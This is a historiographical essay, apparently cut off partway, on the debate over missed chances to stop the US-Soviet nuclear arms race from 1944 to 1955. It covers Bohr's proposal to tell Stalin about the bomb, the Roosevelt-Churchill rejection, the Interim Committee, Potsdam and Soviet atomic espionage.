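# Could the nuclear arms race have been stopped early? The historians' debate over missed opportunities, 1944 to 1955

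## What the historians disagree about

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build atomic weapons and then hydrogen weapons. It began in secret during the Second World War. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August, the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, and by the end of 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Along the way scientists and officials put forward several plans to prevent the race or to limit it, and none of the plans stopped it. Historians have argued since the 1960s over whether any of them could have. They usually have five moments in mind:

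- 1944 to July 1945: the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. His larger idea was openness: states should share knowledge of atomic work and admit one another's observers, so that none would fear a secret lead.
- Autumn 1945: Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, urged President Truman to try a direct approach, meaning a private offer to Moscow on atomic control ahead of any public or United Nations negotiation.
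- 1946: the United States laid before the United Nations a plan for an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union answered with a treaty that would ban the weapons first.
- 1949 to 1952: the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 the engineer Vannevar Bush pressed privately for one more attempt before the first test.
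- 1953 to 1955: after Stalin's death in March 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a pool of atomic material for peaceful use (1953) and mutual inspection from the air (1955). Neither offer put a limit on the number of weapons.

The plans of 1945 and 1946 aimed to place atomic weapons, materials and plants under international control, meaning an agreement or body that binds all states. The hydrogen bomb pledge was much narrower.

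### The weapons, the monopoly and the advisers

An atomic bomb, or fission weapon, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and if enough of the material is close together, the reaction multiplies into an explosion in a fraction of a second. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a bomb would need only 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, according to David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Producing the material is hard because a country must either separate out the rare form of uranium that sustains the explosion or breed plutonium in a reactor, and both methods need large plants and a supply of ore. Plans for international control therefore dealt with mines and factories as much as with bombs.

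Fission weapons have yields of kilotons to hundreds of kilotons. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Chernyshev (2025), a specialist at the Russian weapons centre in Sarov, gives 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 for the Nagasaki bomb.

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission explosion to ignite a second fuel, whose light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Americans at the time called it the "Super." Designers can keep adding fuel, so the yield has no fixed upper limit. The United States set off the first multimegaton explosion in a test on November 1, 1952. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, which Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov describe in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). Its yield was more than three thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

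The two weapons also had different deadlines for a preventive agreement, meaning one that limits a weapon before anyone has it. The deadline was July 1945 for the fission bomb, in the middle of a war, and November 1952 for the hydrogen bomb.

In between, the United States held a monopoly for four years, from the summer of 1945 to August 1949. Its arsenal was small at first. Chernyshev's table lists 6 American atomic weapons in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. By the end of 1949, American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms of plutonium, while the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms, enough for perhaps three Nagasaki-type bombs.

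Very few people advised Roosevelt and Truman on these questions. Roosevelt relied on Bush, who ran American wartime science, on Bush's deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, and on Stimson, but he kept the large decisions to himself. Truman inherited all three advisers. In May 1945 Stimson set up a small group called the Interim Committee. *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) describes it as advising on both military and civilian uses of nuclear energy. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, was a member. Later Truman listened above all to Dean Acheson, who was Byrnes's deputy and became secretary of state himself in 1949. The new Atomic Energy Commission advised on technical matters. David Lilienthal was its chairman, and the financier Lewis Strauss was a member. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the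 Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the commission's committee of scientific advisers.

Stalin's circle was smaller still. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, ran the atomic project. The physicist Igor Kurchatov was its scientific director, and another physicist, Yulii Khariton, headed weapons design. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee of nine under Beria. Its only scientists were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, and Kapitsa withdrew within months. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, ran the project before Beria and conducted the diplomacy afterwards.

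### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The abstract of Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1996), an article about Acheson's effort of 1946, ends with the sentence "Had Acheson succeeded, the Cold War might not have been." McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made a more modest claim about the hydrogen bomb in *The New York Review of Books* in May 1982. He wrote that an alternative path "was never even explored", and added that he was not claiming Stalin would have taken it.

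An available deal is an agreement that both governments would have accepted and kept if it had been offered. An unexplored alternative is a course that nobody with power examined or tried, whether or not it would have worked. To show that a deal was available, a historian needs to know what Stalin wanted, because the claim is about both governments. The files of one government can be enough to show that an alternative went unexplored, if the historian can describe the course and finds no sign that the president or his senior advisers ever looked into it.

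So evidence against one claim may not affect the other. If a document turned up in which Stalin swore to get the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans offered, nobody could still say that a deal was available while he lived. But it would remain true that Truman's government never tried to find out, and a reader might still want to know why. Likewise, proof that officials in Washington were careless or closed-minded would not show what Moscow would have signed.

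Writers still blur the two, and the phrase "missed opportunity" makes this easy to do. Bundy wrote in the same essay that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed", which sounds stronger than his conclusion. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on a history of atomic intelligence, the reviewer Gallagher suggests that officials may have missed early chances to control the arms race because they pushed scientists out of policymaking. That could be a claim that a deal was available, or only a claim about who took part in making policy.

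Other hopes don't depend on an agreement, such as the hope that frankness with Stalin in 1945 would have left less bitterness even if he had still built his bomb. These are also counterfactuals and need their own evidence.

### Five questions for every episode

1. Was there a definite proposal? A shared aim does not count. On November 15, 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada endorsed international control of nuclear energy, as the teaching slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) recall, but that was a goal without terms that anyone could accept or refuse. Some alternatives exist only because a historian worked them out afterwards. Bundy's book *Danger and Survival* (1988) includes one for 1946, a deal that would have let the Soviet Union have bombs but limited numbers and uses on both sides. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books relates, nobody seriously considered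 it at the time. Fermi and Rabi, by contrast, put theirs on paper.

2. Could the American government have adopted it? This covers the president, his advisers, the military and Congress. Historians who study presidents tend to pass over Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Thermonuclear Thucydides*, a largely admiring review of Bundy's book, has one real complaint: he treats congressional and public opinion as something presidents can manage, and seldom asks what follows if they can't.

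3. Would Moscow have accepted it? Until March 1953 this is close to a question about one man. Afterwards it concerns a group of rivals, because the party leadership began to take part in nuclear decisions that Stalin and Beria had kept to themselves. In several of the episodes nobody put the proposal to the Soviet government at all, so historians have to infer the answer from what Soviet leaders said and did about other things.

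4. Could either side have checked compliance? Verification, the means by which one party can tell whether another is keeping an agreement, differs greatly from one proposal to the next. To know that a country is not secretly enriching uranium, inspectors have to get inside its plants. To know that it has not set off a large explosion, they may not have to enter the country: the United States detected the Soviet test of August 1949 from outside Soviet territory.

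5. Would it have lasted? Signatures in 1946 or 1950 would have had to survive new leaders, a war in Korea and steady progress in physics. A short-lived agreement could still have been worth having, but a writer who credits it with preventing the Cold War needs it to have held for decades.

A proposal counts as an available deal only if the answer to all five questions is yes. An unexplored alternative has to meet a lower standard, and nearly all of it concerns Washington: what the course was, whether the government was free to take it, and whether anyone in power considered it. Several of the best-known arguments about missed chances rest on careful answers about Washington and guesswork about Moscow, which historians could hardly avoid for a long time.

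### What each generation could read

The debate in its present form began with *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), by the American historian and political economist Gar Alperovitz. The book named the practice of using possession of the bomb, openly or silently, to gain concessions on other matters. Alperovitz wrote it before the government had opened most of its wartime atomic files. The Atomic Energy Commission's historians had already published the first volume of an official history from records closed to outsiders, and a second followed in 1969, but independent scholars couldn't see much of the material until the 1970s. Martin Sherwin used it in *A World Destroyed* (1975), on wartime atomic policy, and Gregg Herken in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), on the years of monopoly. Barton Bernstein, a Stanford historian, has used the same files in a long series of articles, including a study of the hydrogen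 bomb debate written with the historian of physics Peter Galison (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Richard Rhodes, a journalist, wrote long narrative histories of both bombs, published in 1986 and 1995.

By 1982 an outsider could follow the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb almost day by day. The note at the end of Bundy's essay lists the official history, the hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance, the scientific advisers' reports on the bomb (which the physicist Herbert York had published in the mid-1970s), the State Department's document volumes for 1949 and 1950, and a box number at the Truman Library. Bundy was not a detached scholar, since he had helped Stimson write his memoirs and had served as secretary to a panel on arms policy that Oppenheimer chaired in 1952. But he acknowledged the limits of his material, writing that there had been two decisions to build hydrogen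 bombs and that "only the American decision is open to our close study".

Until the late 1980s, historians had almost no sources on the Soviet side. The most informative Soviet book was a 1967 biography of Kurchatov by his former deputy. Holloway remembers wondering what basis he had for anything he wrote, since he had only official statements, opaque military literature and whatever Washington released about Soviet forces. In the late 1980s he became able to write to Soviet weapons scientists and interview them, including Khariton and Andrei Sakharov. He also went twice to Sarov, the Soviet counterpart to Los Alamos. His *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) drew on those interviews and the first archives to open.

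Memoirs and interviews have their own faults, which Holloway set out in the same Cold War International History Project bulletin. Censorship affected what people published, and a 1988 volume of reminiscences about Kurchatov never mentions Beria. Secrecy within the project also meant that most participants knew only their own part of it. The papers that bear most directly on Stalin's choices were still closed in the Presidential Archive in Moscow. Holloway called the last four years of Stalin's life the most opaque period of Soviet foreign policy. Unfortunately for this debate, those years include Truman's hydrogen bomb decision and the first American hydrogen bomb test.

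Vladislav Zubok, a Russian historian of Soviet foreign policy, was among the first to combine the new Soviet testimony with the documents then beginning to appear. A larger release followed after the Russian president ordered the publication of an official collection of archive papers dating up to 1954, in February 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Orders Publication of Atomic Bomb Papers* (1995). The resulting collection, the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy's *Atomnyi proekt SSSR* (1998), had grown to three volumes in twelve books by 2010. Holloway said in 2018 that these papers would have made his life a lot easier and would change some things in his book, though not its fundamental story.

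Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, and Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, had some of this newer material when they wrote *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). Researchers have since gained wide access to Stalin's personal papers, a collection of about 40,000 documents, and the Stalin Digital Archive has put a large selection online. Radchenko's *To Run the World* (2024) draws on Russian files that were previously closed or hard to reach, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly.

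Historians can learn a great deal from the Russian releases about how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but much less about what Stalin would have accepted in exchange for not building one. The atomic project volumes come from the ministry that built the bombs, and they deal mostly with that work, including decrees, reactors, uranium and prizes. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) reports a further batch, which the foreign intelligence service handed over for the nuclear industry's eightieth anniversary. TASS singles out a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on methods of separating uranium isotopes.

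## Proposals to tell the Soviet Union before Hiroshima, 1944 to July 1945

### Bohr's argument

In 1939 Niels Bohr did not expect anyone to build an atomic bomb soon. He spent the first years of the war in occupied Denmark and escaped by boat to Sweden in September 1943. A few weeks later, in England, he learned how far the British and Americans had got. That winter he joined the American project, officially as a technical adviser, but he also meant to make a political case. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of uranium work, privately backed him.

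People found the case hard to follow. Oppenheimer, who summarized it in lectures that The New York Review of Books later published, remarked that even wise men could fail to know what Bohr was talking about. Put more baldly than Bohr himself put it, the reasoning went like this:

1. The basic science was already public. Physicists all over the world had understood in outline before the war how to release the energy in atomic nuclei, as Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, pointed out.

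2. Other countries could therefore follow, and sooner than the huge American plants suggested. The work had taken less effort than people expected, and it kept turning up easier ways to make the material and to strengthen its effects.

3. The alliance with the Soviet Union would not survive the peace as things stood. Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was quite certain of this, according to Oppenheimer. Once the Allies fell out, fear of a secret American lead would push Moscow into a secret effort of its own.

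4. No agreement could calm that fear unless each country could see what the others were doing. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, quoted a memorandum of March 24, 1945 in which he had called for universal access to scientific information. He had also wanted every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to be open to international control.

5. The time to raise all this was before the bomb existed and while the countries were still allies. If the Americans waited until they were far ahead, Bohr wrote in the same memorandum, their approach might have "the appearance of an attempt to coercion", and no great nation would give in to that.

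Bohr asked only that Roosevelt, or someone who could speak for him, talk privately to Stalin or his representative about the dangers ahead, the need for a common responsibility and the need for an open world. The public would hear about the talks only later, if the two sides reached an understanding and the bomb worked. Oppenheimer does not describe him as asking anyone to hand over designs.

In 1945 Bohr suggested a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organization, to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. But the passages he later published don't settle who would own the plants, what would happen to any bombs already built, or in what order the countries would open up, and they don't deal with a refusal by Stalin. He thought scientists appointed by the governments should work out the details, and he repeatedly told the statesmen that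 only they could judge what was politically possible.

In his memorandum of July 3, 1944, Bohr gave a reason to start talks before anyone had terms to offer. He wrote that the powers could judge one another's sincerity only once they began discussing what concessions each would make, so a government that waited for proof of Soviet good faith before raising the subject would never get it. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, summarizes the memorandum as arguing that continued secrecy was a fallacy and that the problem demanded openness in exchange.

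### Churchill and Roosevelt turn it down

Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and old friend of the president, who had found out about the project on his own. Early in 1944 Frankfurter discussed Bohr's fears with Roosevelt for an hour and a half. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, recounts that Frankfurter came away believing that the bomb worried Roosevelt "to death" and that Bohr could tell "our friends in London" that the president wanted to explore safeguards. Bohr carried this message to England in April.

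Churchill could veto telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, because he and Roosevelt had promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that neither country would share information about it with anyone else without the other's consent. Anderson had already tried and failed to interest Churchill in the postwar question. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 also went badly. Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser, had not prepared Churchill for it, he and Churchill bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in. According to History News Network's *On the Eve of Destruction*, Churchill objected that the new bomb was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs" and did not change the principles of war.

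Bohr tried to repair the damage with a letter on May 22, but it can't have helped much. He wrote at length about the marvels of the American plants and the harmony between British and American scientists, but gave only one cautious sentence to "an eventual competition" and the problem of control. He did not mention the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Roosevelt was much friendlier. He saw Bohr at the White House on August 26, listened to his warnings about a monopoly, and indicated that he agreed. Bohr left believing he had changed American policy. In September he followed up with a note suggesting that scientists from different countries, who had known and trusted one another before the war, might help prepare for talks. Oppenheimer suspected this note did harm.

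Less than four weeks after the White House meeting, Churchill and Roosevelt talked at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialed a one-page aide-mémoire, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic project. First, they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement, insisted on the utmost secrecy, and added that they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Second, they agreed that the two countries would keep working together on military and commercial uses after the war. Third, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

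Bohr had suggested telling one ally privately, not informing the world, and Oppenheimer concluded that the two leaders had totally misunderstood him. That may be too generous to them, because Churchill opposed any approach to Moscow, as Bush and Conant had correctly seen, and a perfect understanding of Bohr would hardly have changed his mind. Bush also misunderstood Bohr, though he was one of the few people in Washington inclined to agree with him. On September 22 Roosevelt called Bush to the White House, with Cherwell present, to ask how far anyone could trust Bohr. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded Bohr's ideas as he understood them: immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and the United States would maintain by controlling the bomb. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

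Nobody seems to have found anything against Bohr. He had declined an invitation from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa to work in Russia, and had told the British about it. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated September 23, Bush reported that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Bohr still lost his access to the president. He also wanted to see Stimson but never did.

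Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to his advisers. His staff misfiled the American copy, apparently because they did not recognize the code name, and after his death Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of the document. Churchill enclosed one in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. So Truman took office without knowing that Roosevelt had refused in writing.

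Historians have disagreed about whether Roosevelt meant what he told Bohr and Frankfurter. Some thought he was sincere in the spring and summer of 1944 but changed his mind by September. Bernstein thinks he was practising "genial deception", his habit of sending visitors away happy, and cites Roosevelt's actions, which are strong evidence of his intentions in 1944. Roosevelt ordered an investigation into how Frankfurter knew about the project, signed an agreement with Churchill in June to corner the world's uranium and thorium, and never spoke with interest about Bohr's idea to any associate.

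Roosevelt's intentions by the time he died are less clear. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, recorded that Roosevelt told him on March 9, 1945 that the time had come to let the Soviets know how far the work had gone. Bernstein suspects that King misunderstood or that Roosevelt was not being honest with him. On March 15 Roosevelt acknowledged to Stimson that he would have to choose between continued secrecy and international control, but he died in April without choosing.

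### The memoranda of Bush and Conant

Bush and Conant reached conclusions similar to Bohr's through different reasoning. They disliked the close partnership with Britain, partly because they thought it would damage relations with the Soviet Union and rule out international control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they told Stimson on September 19, 1944, that the government would have to release selected information about the bomb because a free country could not keep such a secret for long.

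At a White House meeting on September 22, Bush was dismayed to find that Roosevelt had been settling postwar atomic policy with Churchill without asking his own advisers, but he felt unable to object with Cherwell in the room. Three days later he told Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly, held "to control the peace of the world", might drive the Russians to an extraordinary secret effort and lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. He argued that full scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely, and that somebody should explore an international agreement, which "might have some hope of success". Stimson agreed, but doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to get to the bottom of the subject. Bush described the conversation to Conant in another memorandum that Atomic Archive reproduces.

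Bush and Conant sent Stimson their analysis on September 30. According to Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, it came down to this:

- The Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years.
- All countries should freely exchange scientific information on the subject, under an international control organization.
- The organization's inspectors should have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world.

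Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that they also warned about hydrogen bombs. Their estimate was not far off, since the first Soviet atomic test came almost five years after the memorandum. The inspection they asked for went further than anything the Soviet government had accepted before, and they gave no reason to think it would accept this. But their proposal included a forecast, a mechanism and a way to check compliance, so a president could have examined it.

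Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt, and he never saw it. Bush continued to work on the problem indirectly. On October 24 he wrote to Conant about long-term control of biological weapons, a subject they could discuss more openly than the bomb. Restricted Data's *Biological Warfare* (2012) describes this work as a trial balloon for the rules they hoped to recommend for nuclear weapons.

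Stimson was not ready to approach Moscow. On December 31, 1944, he told Roosevelt that he knew the Russians were spying on the project and that nobody could keep the secret permanently, but that the United States should hold back until it was sure of "a real quid pro quo". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. Unlike Bohr, Stimson wanted Soviet concessions before the United States was frank with Moscow, but he did not say which concessions.

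### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) gave Truman the same warning on April 25, that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely. He added that whether to share it, and on what terms, had become a primary question of foreign policy. Truman agreed to a committee. While Stimson was setting it up, he was also thinking of the bomb as leverage, and on May 15 he wondered in his diary whether it would be ready as a "master card" when Truman met Stalin in July.

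On May 31, the Interim Committee met with four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, and people with power finally discussed whether to tell the Soviet Union. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of inviting two Russian scientists to watch the first test. James Byrnes opposed telling the Russians even in general terms because he feared that Stalin would ask to become a partner. He wanted to push research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Bush and Conant still favored free exchange of information within a control organization.

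The argument rested on a disagreement about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Groves told people it would need twenty years, and if he was right, the United States could take its time in using its monopoly. On Bush and Conant's estimate, the monopoly would end within four years. The committee tentatively accepted Byrnes's view that the United States should keep its lead while seeking better political agreements with Moscow.

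When Stimson briefed Truman on June 6, he described a scheme in which every country would publish its atomic work and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. He admitted that the Soviets might not agree. He insisted that the United States reveal no secrets until the controls were in place, which again reversed the order Bohr had proposed.

In June 1945 a committee of seven project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on using the bomb against Japan. The Franck Report argued that if the United States attacked a Japanese city unannounced, it would lose the trust that any control agreement required and set off an arms race. The committee preferred to demonstrate the bomb first in an uninhabited place, before representatives of many nations. The Soviet Union would then have learned of the bomb along with everyone else, later and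 more publicly than Bohr had in mind. Both Bohr and the committee believed that the way other countries first learned of the bomb would affect what they would agree to afterwards.

Over lunch on May 31, some members of the Interim Committee had already discussed warning Japan with a demonstration of the bomb. They dismissed the idea because the bomb might not go off, or the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the target area.

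The scientists had more success on the question of telling the Russians. Oppenheimer and his three colleagues recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future before it firmly decided to use the bomb. On June 21 the committee changed its position and recommended that Truman tell the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was working on an atomic bomb and expected to use it against Japan. He might also suggest later talks to ensure that the weapon "would become an aid to peace".

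The members had moved some way toward Bohr's position, but late. By his reasoning of March, a message could easily sound like pressure if it came just as the bomb became ready, from a government that had already decided to use it.

### Potsdam

The first test succeeded on July 16, the day before the Potsdam conference opened. Byrnes and Churchill both opposed saying anything about the bomb. Stimson, who had now seen the Red Army and the Soviet police state up close, began to doubt that any control organization could work if it depended on a country ruled that way. On July 20, according to diary entries published by the State Department, he asked Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, about the chances of encouraging free speech in Russia. Harriman, who had spent nearly four years there, was pessimistic about getting the country to change its system in any way. Stimson then advised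 Truman to go slowly and to consider first how the United States might use its monopoly to change the Soviet state.

After the session of July 24, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter, to keep things casual, and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin, who already knew about the project from his spies, said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

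Truman left out almost everything the committee had recommended. He did not call the weapon atomic or hint at future talks or control. The Department of Energy's historians conclude that he did the minimum necessary to warn the Soviets before using the bomb. According to Oppenheimer, Truman spoke to Stalin at all because those around him agreed that doing so would spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing. Less than four weeks later, Stalin signed the decree that set up Beria's committee.

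### Was a chance lost?

The historians who regret the failure to tell the Soviet Union earlier do not claim to know what Stalin would have accepted. Martin Sherwin wrote in 1973, in a passage that Bernstein quotes with approval, that if Roosevelt really was worried about the bomb's effect on relations with Moscow, "he took no action to remove the potential danger". Sherwin added that Roosevelt did not try to find out whether the Soviets might cooperate. The Department of Energy's historians, who drew on both Sherwin's book and Bundy's *Danger and Survival*, also make no claim about how Stalin would have responded. Oppenheimer mourned the lost chance to try to persuade the Russians from the beginning to be "our collaborators, allies, and guarantors of the peace", but he did not say that they would have agreed.

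The label "unexplored alternative" fits Roosevelt's handling of the idea of telling the Soviets well enough, but it fits that of Truman's government less well. Roosevelt heard the idea several times from Frankfurter and Bohr, and if Bernstein is right, he also had a policy of his own, which was to exclude the Soviets and keep his options open. But he nodded at the idea without examining it. The suggestion he and Churchill rejected on paper was not the one Bohr had made, and the only serious staff analysis never reached him. Under Truman, the Interim Committee did examine the question and recommended a modest version of the idea, which the president then mostly ignored.

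The case that a deal was available is much weaker. Bohr had no terms to offer Stalin. Churchill opposed disclosure, and the Quebec Agreement gave him the right to object, although Britain was by then the junior partner and there is no sign that Roosevelt pressed him to relent. Telling Stalin about the bomb would not have committed him to anything. He could have thanked Roosevelt, as he later thanked Truman, and continued work on his own bomb. Early disclosure might also have caused problems. Bernstein guesses that Roosevelt and Stimson kept silent partly because a formal announcement would have led to Soviet questions, and then to a demand to share in the work, which they were not prepared to handle. While the project remained officially secret, Stalin could not raise it without admitting to espionage.

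Bohr's defenders can answer the objection about terms by saying that he wanted to build trust first, because he believed no inspection rules would satisfy governments that already saw each other as enemies. Even if an approach in 1944 had failed completely, it could have taught Washington something about Soviet intentions before it settled its own policy. Later work gives some support to Bohr's timing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the negotiations of 1946 had more than enough reasons to fail. One of those reasons was a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and Bohr wanted to approach the Soviets before then.

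This reply is a good argument for trying, but a less convincing one that the attempt would have succeeded. The openness Bohr asked for was harder for the Soviet Union to grant than for almost any other country. Bohr knew this, and Oppenheimer says he hoped the offer itself "might alter the whole character of Soviet policy". A private conversation in 1944 would have had to bring about that change. Nobody has shown that Stalin was open to such a change, and the men who dealt with him at Potsdam came away thinking that he was not.

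A review in Not Even Past of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* quotes their judgment that the scientists' effect on American bomb policy after 1944 "had become inconsequential", and calls it contentious. The judgment seems roughly right for these months. Oppenheimer and his colleagues changed the committee's recommendation in June 1945, but this made very little difference to what Stalin heard in July.

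Telling Stalin about the bomb project might not have earned even some goodwill, because an ally would have been telling him late about something he had already discovered. Roosevelt had known since September 1943 that Soviet spies were reporting on the project.

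## What Soviet spies had already reported, and what that does to the case for openness

Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about a project that Soviet agents had been following since 1941. Some people think this defeats the case for his proposal, and others think it strengthens it. Which view is right depends on what the agents had reported, by what date, and whether anyone in Moscow believed them.

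### The British report and Beria's suspicion

Britain's MAUD committee, which estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds of enriched uranium, finished its report in July 1941. A copy reached Moscow that October. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed the report to the Soviet embassy in London.

Moscow did not act on the report, because the German army was advancing on the city and the weapon was still years away. Beria also thought the report might be a plant, because what the Cambridge spies sent seemed too good. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer as saying Beria feared that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work that had no future. His fear was understandable in 1941,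 when nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Soviet physicists had meanwhile come close to the British conclusion on their own. In 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who also used it for the memorandum that led to the MAUD committee. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish the result.

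Moscow already had the idea of a bomb, but it had no reason to think that anyone could build one soon. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the secret reports overturned an assumption that such a weapon was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

### Kurchatov reads the files

In the autumn of 1942 Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for Beria, analyzed the incoming reports, and Beria used the analysis in a paper addressed to Stalin. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes both documents. On September 28 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway attributes the order partly to information about German work that had reached Stalin by a different route.

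Kurchatov first saw the intelligence that October or November, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. In an assessment he sent to Molotov on November 27, he concluded that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had believed and that the people who wrote the British report were clearly very good. He also suggested a special committee under Molotov to manage the work. In 1943 he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising it, that the material gave his laboratory important guidelines and let it skip many laborious stages of research.

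Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where any of this came from. He would propose a promising line of research in a seminar, and they would do the calculations and experiments independently. This gave him a reputation for brilliant intuition, which suffered when his intelligence reports were later released. Other scientists came to believe that a second secret group was working on the same problems.

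By September 1944 Kurchatov was reading a new batch of about 3,000 pages. On the 29th he wrote to Beria that other countries had concentrated scientific and engineering resources on an unprecedented scale. He complained that the Soviet position was still completely unsatisfactory, above all in the supply of uranium and the means of separating it. His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff. Beria took charge of the project in December, and in May 1945 the two men asked for only about 400 more people.

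The Soviet government had thousands of pages on the Manhattan Project but was still running its own effort as a laboratory. Stalin had ignored good intelligence before. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, Holloway compares Stalin's handling of the bomb reports with his handling of the warnings, some of them conflicting, that preceded the German invasion of 1941.

### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British bomb team, moved to Los Alamos in 1944. His most useful early reports were about plutonium. Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, and the neutrons they release can start the chain reaction too early. If a bomb brings two pieces of plutonium together too slowly, it blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted. The Americans avoided this with implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium inward very fast. Soviet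 physicists had no plutonium samples to test, and Holloway says the problem was totally new to them.

Fuchs later supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos who was a teenager when he first approached the Soviets, separately gave them information about implosion. With two sources in the same laboratory, Moscow could check one against the other, which must have mattered to a police chief who suspected deception.

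Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on a report drawn from what Fuchs had provided. They could have tried their own design, but Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to finish quickly. In the early 1990s the KGB released about 300 pages of its atomic files, including this report, to a Russian institute for publication. The atomic power ministry had the journal issue withdrawn in 1992 because two of the documents might breach the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons, but copies still got out. Holloway noted in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that the report was one of the two.

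Spies also told Moscow about the first test in advance. A summary of several agents' reports, prepared for Beria, forecast a plutonium explosion on July 10, 1945, with a yield of 5 kilotons. The date was six days too early, and the yield was far too low. Stalin appears to have received the summary just before he reached Potsdam.

It is less clear whether Stalin knew that the Americans intended to drop the bomb on Japan. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported this as well. But Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan, and he believes Hiroshima came as a shock. His later statement seems more reliable because he made it after the large releases of Russian documents.

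### How much time the spying saved

Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year, but that the intelligence would have been useless without the physicists' own calculations. They work at the institute Kurchatov founded, which has a stake in how much credit physicists get. Carnegie Quarterly estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 with no information about the American one, which would mean that intelligence saved two or three years.

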